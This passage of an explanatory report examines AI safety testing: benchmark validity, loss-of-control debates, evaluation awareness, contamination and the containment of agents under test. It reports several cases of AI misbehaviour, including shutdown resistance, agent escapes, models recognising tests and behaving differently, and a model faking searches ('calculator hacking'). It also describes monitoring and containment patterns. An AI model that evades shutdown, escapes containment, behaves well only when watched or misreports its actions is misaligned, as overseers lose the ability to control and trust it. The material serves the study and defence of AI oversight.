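| Tier | Pillars | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental safety | Six kinds of harmful content, such as privacy violations and hate; risky behaviour by agents | 35 |
| Extended safety | Robots, science, social behaviour, environment, catastrophic risks | 35 |
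| Industrial safety | Eight sectors, including finance, healthcare and employment | 24 |

The tests come from three sources. For new subjects, safety researchers wrote sample cases, a language model produced variations and people checked the results. Tests for other subjects are altered versions of existing ones. For example, some exam questions include "I believe the answer is" and a wrong answer, to see whether a model will agree with the user. The rest are established safety tests. GPT-4o graded most of the open-ended answers. The score is the percentage of answers that violate the rules, so lower is better.

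They tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which newer models have since overtaken. The results below come from the parts of the benchmark closest to the hiring tool and the poisoner.

| Violations (%) | Employment | Employment, with jailbreaks | Illegal use | Chemistry | Mass harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 18.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 30.0 | 2.0 | 8.9 | 38.3 |
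| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3 | 34.0 | 0 | 9.8 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 16.0 | 0 | 9.1 | 94.4 |

A request for help with a poisoning could fall under any of the last three columns, yet DeepSeek-V3.2 looks perfectly safe in one and extremely unsafe in another. None of the columns measures poisoning alone, and the mass-harm tests use different and probably harder questions. Still, a regulator who asked only for the "illegal use" score would get a very different impression of the model from one who asked for the "mass harm" score.

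The employment score is also weak evidence about a hiring tool. Without jailbreaks, it rises in steps of 3.33 points, which implies only 30 questions. By the 3/*n* rule, a model that passed all 30 could still fail up to 10 percent of the time. More importantly, the score counts individual bad answers, and a tool that ranks older people slightly lower across thousands of applications might never give an answer that looks wrong on its own. An assessor would have to compare results between groups to detect this, as in the loan example.

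### Giving "controllable" an observable meaning

Testers cannot directly measure whether a system is controllable, so they have to choose a behaviour that stands for it, such as whether the system stops when a person tells it to. Tong and colleagues test this under "safe interruptibility" by giving a model a long task with a strong incentive to finish and then telling it to stop. They also use scenario questions on "loss of control and power seeking", which cover acquiring resources, expanding influence and resisting shutdown.

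| Violations (%) | Interruption | Loss of control and power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 17 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 ties for the least controllable model on one measure and for the most controllable on the other. ByteDance's Doubao shows nearly the reverse. A model may describe good behaviour in a scenario and still carry on with a task, or the two tests may measure different things. A framework that requires a system to be "controllable" therefore needs to specify the behaviour, the situation and the maximum failure rate. For example, if a customer types "stop" while a bank's chatbot is preparing a transfer, the chatbot must cancel the transfer before any money moves, in at least 9,999 of 10,000 trials.

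A test can also measure something other than what its label describes. Tong and colleagues use GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, to measure "scalable oversight", meaning people's ability to supervise work that is too hard for them to check in full. GPQA can show whether a model knows the answers, but it doesn't involve a supervisor. Fourteen of the 21 models with a score have violation rates between 74 and 79 percent, close to the 75 percent error rate expected from guessing on GPQA's four-option questions. Many of these models do far better on GPQA elsewhere, so the scores may reflect how the answers were graded more than a failure of oversight.

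### Refusing more and helping less

Objectives can also conflict. Suppose a chatbot gets 10,000 questions about toxic substances, and ten come from people who want to hurt someone. The developer can choose between two settings, whose refusal rates are made up for this example.

| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses dangerous requests | 95% | 80% |
| Refuses honest requests | 20% | 2% |
| Dangerous requests refused, out of 10 | 9.5 | 8 |
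| Honest requests refused, out of 9,990 | 1,998 | 200 |

The strict setting blocks 1.5 more dangerous requests and turns away about 1,800 more honest people, or roughly 1,200 for each additional dangerous request blocked. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile if the answer would help someone make a nerve agent, but it is harder to defend if the information is in any pharmacy leaflet and one of the honest users is a parent whose child has just swallowed something.

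The ForesightSafety Bench score counts only violations, so a model can do well on its tests of harmful content by refusing everything. The Chinese standard's paired refusal tests prevent this, but they don't settle how many honest users a developer should turn away to stop one poisoner. A better model can turn away fewer honest users and stop more poisoners. Once the developer has chosen a model, though, changing how readily it refuses usually improves one of these results and worsens the other.

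### How much risk is acceptable

Few frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. NIST and the European code let each organisation set its own limit. CAICT's January 2026 report similarly tells companies to adopt criteria that determine how much risk they accept. It also acknowledges that the probability of someone using AI to make biochemical weapons is hard to calculate. The Chinese standard's pass marks limit the share of unacceptable answers, but not the harm those answers might do.

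A limit on harm can be turned into a limit on test results. Suppose a government accepts at most a 1-in-10,000 chance a year that a model enables a mass poisoning. It expects 20 serious attempts a year, and thinks that an attacker with a full set of instructions would succeed 1 percent of the time. If *p* is the chance that an attacker gets the instructions from the model,

20 × *p* × 0.01 ≤ 0.0001, so *p* ≤ 0.0005.

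At most one attacker in 2,000 could succeed against the model. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need to run about 6,000 independent attacks without a success to show this. The Chinese standard's 95 percent refusal threshold would be a hundred times too weak even if each attacker asked only once.

All three inputs are guesses, and the number of attempts could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The main argument against publishing such a limit is therefore that a precise number can hide a weak estimate. But a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it writes it down. If it publishes its guesses, critics can at least dispute them one at a time.

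Expert opinion can't supply the limit either, because experts' estimates of how likely a catastrophe is don't establish how likely a society should allow it to be. Saeri and colleagues used 10 percent to compare the panel's estimates and explicitly did not offer it as an objective threshold.

### The dispute over loss of control

Loss of control means people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all cover at least some routes to it, such as sabotage by a model or automated AI research. CAICT, a state-affiliated think tank, considers it less urgent. In a November 2025 report, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity, according to AI Safety in China.

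| Priority | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High | Not specified | Serious, likely and already present in current systems |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Likely and mature, but less severe |
| Medium-low | Self-aware AI and loss of control | Very severe, but unlikely in the near term and technologically immature |
| Low | Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage | Limited threat |

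The argument for this ranking is that regulators have limited staff, chatbots already leak data, and useful rules are hard to write for technology that doesn't exist yet. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring of the danger and technical preparation for it.

One objection is that a ranking of this kind can depend on the arithmetic used. Suppose an assessor scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A data leak might score 2 × 5 = 10 and loss of control 5 × 1 = 5, so the leak ranks first. But if the leak is certain and costs $5 million, while loss of control has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected losses are $5 million and $100 million, so loss of control ranks first. Scores from 1 to 5 don't show how much worse the worst outcomes are. On the Delphi panel's scale, a "substantial" harm involves up to 99 casualties, while the next level,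 "severe", extends to a million deaths.

CAICT's use of technological maturity is also debatable. An immature technology is less likely to cause harm soon, but CAICT already counted that under likelihood. And if safeguards take ten years to develop, people need to start work on them before the technology matures.

Other Chinese experts take loss of control more seriously. In the same month, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, warned that advanced AI could threaten "even human survival". It proposed international emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and halting deployment. Zeng Yi, a senior author of ForesightSafety Bench, was one of the committee's two leaders. The legal scholar Zhou Hui has argued that China's central government should have the power to suspend the development of specific high-risk systems,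 under strict conditions to prevent abuse. These are experts' proposals, and AI Safety in China notes that official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

The Delphi survey doesn't clearly support either side. The panel's five most severe risks did not include "AI pursuing its own goals", the category closest to loss of control. They did include "dangerous capabilities", which covers deception and a system's ability to spread copies of itself. Whether experts rank loss of control near the top therefore depends partly on how the repository separates these two categories.

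Companies' public statements are no clearer. Saeri and colleagues studied large companies and found that 85 percent of general-purpose AI developers acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment. The sample included only companies listed on stock markets, so it left out several leading developers. A company may also work on a risk without mentioning it in public.

Newer evidence partly weakens CAICT's assumption about likelihood. CAICT reported in January 2026 that OpenAI's o3 model had resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests by Palisade Research. Since then, the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's September incident have shown that escape is possible. For a lasting loss of control, a system would also have to avoid detection and then resist every attempt to stop it. OpenAI detected and stopped the September agent, so that case gives much less reason to think these later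 steps are likely. The November 2025 ranking should therefore move up, but the incidents alone do not show how far.

### Evidence that would settle which categories belong

Records of incidents are the best guide to harms that already happen. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers describe in their models' documentation, the risks that researchers list in the MIT repository, and 869 real incidents. Researchers emphasised governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together accounted for fewer than 15 percent of incidents. Developers wrote more about bias and technical failures. Neither group paid much attention to fraud and manipulation, which were common among the incidents, and this is a good reason to give fraud a prominent place in any list.

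The same method can't show that a category should be removed. The incidents come mostly from news reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about a deepfake than about an applicant whom a hiring tool rejected. Rare disasters are also easy to miss. A kind of harm that never appears among the 869 incidents could still make up about 0.3 percent of all incidents, and one such event might do more damage than all the others. For these risks, researchers need evidence about the separate steps that lead to harm, such as trials of whether a model helps novices, or reports of systems that escaped but did little damage.

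A different kind of study could test how well the categories sort real incidents. Researchers could collect several hundred incidents and near misses that appeared after the lists were published, and ask coders in China, the United States and Europe to classify them independently under each list. They would count the cases that fit no category, those that fit several, and those on which coders disagreed. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes a taxonomy that focuses coders on the essential details of each case, which could reduce disagreement. Rao and colleagues found that many of their language model's apparent errors came from overlapping categories. If coders repeatedly confused "weapons" with "dangerous capabilities", the lists' authors could merge the two or write a clearer rule for separating them.

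It would also help to know whether a category changes how people test or repair a system. Splitting discrimination into nine kinds is worthwhile if it leads testers to find bias against older applicants that they would otherwise have missed, but one category is enough if every kind leads to the same test and the same repair.

Some disagreements about what counts as a risk would remain even with perfect data. The Chinese standard lists harm to the national image as a risk, while many people elsewhere would think it more harmful for a chatbot to refuse to criticise a government. Researchers can measure how often a chatbot does either, but deciding which belongs on the list is a political choice.

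## What test results show about safety

Experts disagree about how much safety test results can prove. China's generative AI standard sets pass marks for companies to meet before launch, while OpenAI treats any single capability result as a lower bound on what a model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement by an international group of researchers, describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

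A failed test is strong evidence that a system is unsafe, because the failure has already happened, while a passed test is weaker evidence that it is safe. How much weaker depends on the test method.

| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Question bank | How often a model gives acceptable answers to prepared questions | Questions that nobody wrote |
| Automated benchmark | Success on fixed tasks that software can score | Harms that software can't score; answers the model has already seen |
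| Red teaming | Whether skilled people can cause a failure in the time they have | How often ordinary users would meet that failure |
| Trial with participants | Whether access to a model changes what people can do | Small effects; newer models |
| Monitoring after release | How often known failures occur in real use | Failures that the detectors don't recognise |

The bank's test of 500 questions about fees could not have revealed the hostile reference line. A red team with access to the payment records might have found it, but could not have estimated how often thieves would use it. Monitoring could have measured how often they did, but only after customers had started losing money.

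### Whether the score tracks the risk

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence of what the test is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 percent of the articles presenting them defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute, such as those of "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and only 16 percent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Two reviewers judging the same article agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

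Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it handles larger ones. The bank's fee test would have a similar weakness if staff wrote every question in tidy sentences but customers didn't always write that way.

The format of a question can change a model's safety score. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave models the same questions with and without multiple-choice answers. Removing the options raised the average score for avoiding social bias by about 5 percentage points, and the score for not simply agreeing with the user by about 20. Software scored the multiple-choice answers while a language model graded the open ones, so some of the difference may come from the grading. A rule that requires "90 percent on a bias test"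 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the format and the grader.

A more direct check for dangerous capabilities is whether people can do more with the model than without it. The inconclusive biological results in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) came from questions about hazardous knowledge and faulty laboratory procedures. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of hands-on laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use leading language models without the usual safety filters, while the others had only the ordinary internet.

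Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). Language models had already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, but in the laboratory they often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial doesn't show that the models were harmless, because so few people finished that a trial of this size would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69 percent of them grew cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.6 times. The result also applies only to models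 from mid-2025.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied 57 novices working on biology problems at a computer. This design avoids the cost of a laboratory, but it can't show whether people could carry out the work by hand.

### Weak attempts understate ability

Testers who make only a weak effort to find out what a model can do get a falsely reassuring answer. One common shortcut is to stop the model too soon. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the effect of this shortcut in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* by giving six models far more tokens than testers usually allow. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and they determine most of the cost of a test.

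| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so the average gain is between one and two problems. McFadyen and colleagues also counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right, even when the model could not identify which one. This scoring overstates the model's usefulness to someone who needs a single reliable answer. The scoring is fairer for cyberattacks, where an attacker can run each piece of code to see whether it works.

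Larger token budgets reveal more ability on cyber tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models solved around 8 percent of the tasks in its cyber suite only when the token limit was 10 million or more. An evaluator with a smaller budget would have recorded that the models couldn't solve those tasks. A test also can't measure a model's full ability if it is too easy. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the suite's longest tasks, which are up to 12 hours long, so the suite can't show how much further their abilities go.

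Academic papers often omit details that would reveal weak testing. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Of the full-text articles about models with a reasoning mode, only 21 percent disclosed whether it was switched on. The typical paper also tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. In the main estimate, the gap was larger than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was only about a third as large among the 746 papers that gave their test dates, so the main estimate depends partly on guesses about when researchers ran their tests. By either estimate, a regulator who relied on this literature would tend to underestimate current models.

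### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

A benchmark can be sound when it is released and lose its value later. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems drawn from reports of real faults in 12 open-source projects. A model receives the report and the project's code and writes a fix, which software checks with tests the model has not seen. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. It became a standard measure for new models, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depends partly on tracking the ability that the benchmark was meant to measure.

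OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, the first being that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4 percent). In one case, the tests accepted a fix only if it included a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the bug report. In another, the bug report described one fault, but the tests checked for three.

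If those 82 problems were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or about 84 percent. The best reported score was already 80.9 percent, so the benchmark had little room left to measure progress. The flaws affect at least 16 percent of the set, more than the earlier outside estimate of 5 to 10 percent by Epoch AI, which it cites in *SWE-bench Verified*.

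OpenAI's second reason was contamination, which means that the test material was in a model's training data. To check for this, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns on each problem. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a detail that the problem did not mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled that detail from the project's release notes.

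Faulty tests lower a model's score and contamination raises it, so a score of 80.9 percent could be too low or too high. Scores also depend on the testers' own software, and they rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its tools and token limits for the benchmark in February 2026. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same search found contamination there too, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. Because its problems are also public, SWE-bench Pro may become unreliable in the same way. Tests of dangerous abilities have the same weakness, which is why OpenAI had to build a new one for Astra.

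### Models that recognise a test

Test results predict real behaviour only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to read records of its own work and classify each as a test or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

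*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests, drawn from 13 benchmarks, from real conversations. It used AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. The exact figures are uncertain, partly because the models' judgements also depended on which AI system had written the replies in the real conversations.

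Both studies asked the models directly, but a model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. The reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of runs on tests for scheming or cheating, but in only 0.018 percent of real conversations. A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found a detectable difference between tests and real use in all of them.

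Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), earlier studies found that models that spontaneously mention a test also refuse more requests and get higher safety scores. This could be because the most test-like requests are also the most obviously harmful. Experiments that alter the model's reasoning are more informative, but their results conflict. In one experiment described in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, but in another, with open-weight models, it barely affected their answers.

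*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

Tests could greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a chatbot misbehaves in 1 percent of real conversations, recognises 99 percent of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.01 percent of tests, a hundredth of the real rate. More tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong figure. Tests could also overstate misbehaviour, if a model behaves worse because it has worked out that nothing in the test is real.

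### What 3,000 trials without a failure allow

Suppose a test is valid and realistic, and the model doesn't recognise it as a test. If the model completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent by the 3/*n* rule. This rule is a shortcut for a longer calculation. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 3,000 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.001.

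| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bank still couldn't rule out 20 failures a day when handling 20,000 questions a day. That many failures may be acceptable if they are slightly wrong fees, but not if they are stolen transfers.

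The trials also have to be independent. If testers reword each of 100 questions 30 times, they have 3,000 results. But if the model responds the same way to every version of a question, those results are only as informative as 100 trials, and the true failure rate could be as high as 3 percent.

Even a large sample of ordinary use can miss rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of a million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of including one. They suggest that testers could sample risky conversations more heavily and then adjust the estimate to account for the oversampling.

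Red teams are better at finding rare problems, but their results are hard to turn into a rate. If a team finds one successful attack in a week, the model might have one weak point or thousands.

### The model alone and the system in use

Many safety benchmarks send a question straight to a model and grade the reply. In use, the model is often part of a larger system, or scaffold, that splits up tasks, calls tools and filters answers. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, alone and inside three kinds of scaffold, for a total of 60,112 graded answers. Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point, and the third lowered it by 7.3 points.

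The third scaffold divides each question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the replies. It often dropped the multiple-choice options, so the copies answered a different kind of question from the one in the benchmark. Some of the 7.3 points may be due to this change of format.

The models also differed widely, which the average does not show. On the questions about agreeing with the user, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company choosing between the two by their scores alone could pick the worse one for its product. Gringras concludes that testers need to examine each configuration separately.

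Safeguards matter as much as scaffolds. After the bank limited its chatbot to paying people the customer had paid before, the model was no better at resisting a hostile reference line. A test of the model alone would still have found it preparing transfers to thieves about 1 percent of the time, while a test of the whole system would have shown those transfers to strangers failing. The bank needs both results because the first shows how much it relies on the payment rule, which somebody might later remove.

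Testing the whole system is difficult. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how a company tested customer-service agents in simulated conversations. Any tool that could change a customer's records returned an invented reply, which kept the tests safe but left the real back-end systems untested. If the bank tested its transfers this way, it would learn which payments the chatbot requested, but not whether its payment system would carry them out correctly.

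### Testing agents without causing harm

An agent under test can cause damage before anyone releases it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) explains that a conventional program that fails a test stays the same until a programmer changes it, whereas an agent can respond to failure by making a new plan, writing itself a tool or asking another agent for help. Testers usually give the agent a goal without prescribing the method, so if the intended route doesn't work, it may see the open internet as another way to reach the goal. During 2026, agents in tests at more than one company reached real systems that belonged to other people.

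Testers may also have to switch off some safeguards to see what the model would do without them, and they may want to let a failure continue so that they can study it. Letting a failure continue is safe only if nothing can leave the test environment. In normal operation, every safeguard should be active and staff should block unsafe actions immediately.

Lu, a researcher at Australia's national science agency, proposes five design patterns.

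- *Nested containment*: a second, independent barrier surrounds the test environment and protects real systems if the agent gets through the first.
- *Diverse supervisors*: several people or AI systems with different expertise assess a risky action before it goes ahead.
- *Independent verifier*: someone checks separate evidence, such as a record of network traffic, to confirm that a barrier blocked what it was supposed to block.
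- *Silent monitoring*: findings go to the staff and never back to the agent, which might otherwise learn what they are looking for.
- *Coordinated shutdown*: the controls stop the agent and also any work that it has delegated or scheduled.

The last pattern deals with programs that an agent may have set up to start a task as soon as they stop receiving a regular signal from it. Staff would need to disable any such program before stopping the agent. Even then, they couldn't undo a change the agent had already made to someone else's system.

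Some barriers can work even against a very capable agent, because nobody has to understand the agent's plan to block all its internet connections. The verifier matters because such a barrier can be set up wrongly without anyone noticing, for example when a network service has the wrong settings. The five patterns are a sensible design, but Lu doesn't measure how well they work, so others still have to test them.

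Isolation can also make a test less informative. An agent without internet access may fail at tasks it could do with it, and an artificial environment is easier to recognise. Lu suggests placing simulated outside systems between the two barriers. The bank could do this with a copy of its payment system and invented customers, so testers could watch a theft from start to finish without anyone losing money.

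### What imperfect tests are good for

Defenders of testing accept most of these criticisms but reply that imperfect tests still catch failures. The customer-service tests in *Screen Before You Serve* ran 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and revealed changes that had made the agents behave worse, failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. The tests found these faults without a perfect model of real customers, and the company could fix them before any customer encountered them.

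Even a flawed test can show which of two versions of a model is better, if the flaw affects both equally. Such comparisons are sound when the versions are similar and tested under identical conditions. They are less reliable between different companies' models, since the same scaffold moved Claude's and Llama's scores in opposite directions.

Williams and colleagues provide the best evidence for a better method. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. They counted different kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after release, compared the forecasts with real use. Across four releases they analysed about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts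 that had caused trouble before, cover only disallowed content such as sexual material. On those categories the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the usual tests 54 percent. GPT-5.2 judged simulated conversations to be tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. It also underestimated "calculator hacking" 21-fold, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix. The comparison with real use left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

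Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that change. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools' replies and another model to distinguish real records from simulated ones. At first, the second model mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. When the simulating model could also use the original files, earlier tool replies and read-only access to live services, the error rate rose to 49.5 percent, close to guessing.

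Evidence also supports some simpler improvements. McFadyen and colleagues showed that larger token budgets reveal abilities that tests with smaller budgets miss, at least on some benchmarks. OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench Pro suggests that newer problems are less affected by contamination. Bean and colleagues make eight sensible recommendations for benchmark designers, such as defining precisely what a test should measure, but their review did not test whether following them makes scores more accurate.

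Outsiders can use a weaker form of the OpenAI method. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 64 percent of comparisons, these forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when using recent private data. An independent tester could therefore roughly check a company's forecast, but would need the company's own records for a good check.

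## What is known about how well assurance works

To judge whether AI companies' safety claims deserve confidence, researchers have graded the companies' published frameworks. METR has gone further and reviewed Anthropic's arguments about the risk of its models. Both kinds of review have found weak commitments and weak reasoning, but neither has measured how often a system that passes such checks turns out to be dangerous.

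### The 2024 rubric

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading companies' frameworks on seven criteria in three categories. Only four companies had published a safety framework at the time.

| Category | Question for the grader | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | If the company followed the framework, would risks stay acceptable? | Credibility, robustness |
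| Adherence | Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment of the responsible staff |
| Assurance | Can third parties confirm that the framework would work and that the company will follow it? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

The rubric also has 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete. One indicator for credibility is whether a clear causal path leads from the company's threat models, thresholds and tests to an acceptable level of risk. Each criterion gets its own grade from A to F, so a company that clearly explains a plan that would not work could get an A for transparency and an F for credibility.

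Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to collect grades: a survey of outside researchers, a Delphi study, or an audit with access to confidential information and key staff. The choice matters most for grading adherence, because a grader who has read only the company's commitments has to guess whether it will keep them. Even graders who know the facts may find compliance hard to judge. They could disagree, for example, about whether OpenAI's partial pause over Astra complied with its framework.

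Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders may struggle to tell the six grades apart. They give all seven criteria equal weight, although some probably matter more than others. They also don't specify which commitments would earn a good grade, so a company that gets a D may not know what to change.

### Twelve developers and 65 criteria

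A team at the research organisation SaferAI published a more detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025). It scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gives a score, quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagrees can dispute its result line by line.

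Many of the criteria test whether a framework contains a measurable "if-then" rule. The company should first state how much risk it accepts, as a probability and a severity. It should then name a measurable sign of danger and the standard its safeguards must meet once that sign appears. An invented example is "If the model doubles novices' success at a laboratory task, our filters must stop 999 of every 1,000 related requests." If the company can't meet the standard, it should pause.

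Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
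| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the best existing practice on every criterion. For example, if one company scores 80 percent for its risk officer and zero for internal audit, and another scores zero for its risk officer and 60 percent for internal audit, their equally weighted averages are 40 and 30 percent. A company that matched the better score on each would average 70 percent. Many companies leave out commitments that a competitor has already made, so immature science can't explain all of the low scores. The gap between actual scores and the ceiling is widest in governance, where companies can borrow methods from older industries.

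Most companies scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks. None reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they might do rather than safeguards they would use. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often use phrases like "may consider" for important steps, such as pausing. California's SB 53 penalises companies that violate their own frameworks. Because a promise to consider pausing is almost impossible to break, this wording may give companies a legal advantage.

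Stelling and colleagues warn that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a score of 34 percent does not mean that a framework removes a third of the risk. They also warn that documents may not match practice and that the scoring involved subjective judgement. The criteria follow an earlier proposal led by one of the team, so the scores partly measure agreement with SaferAI's own idea of good risk management. The bank could score well by promising to check everything its chatbot reads, even if it never did so, while a careful company that wrote little down would score badly.

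The scores are also out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy, dropping a firm promise and offering more information instead. This should lower its score for treatment but raise its score for transparency, and a single total would hide both changes.

### What 24 governments have in place

If companies' promises are vague, governments could do more of the checking, but many are poorly prepared for it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the World Internet Conference and published in November, compares 24 countries. It uses public information available by the end of August to sort each country into one of five tiers on 22 indicators. Countries in the top two tiers have "relatively stable arrangements".

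| Indicator | Countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
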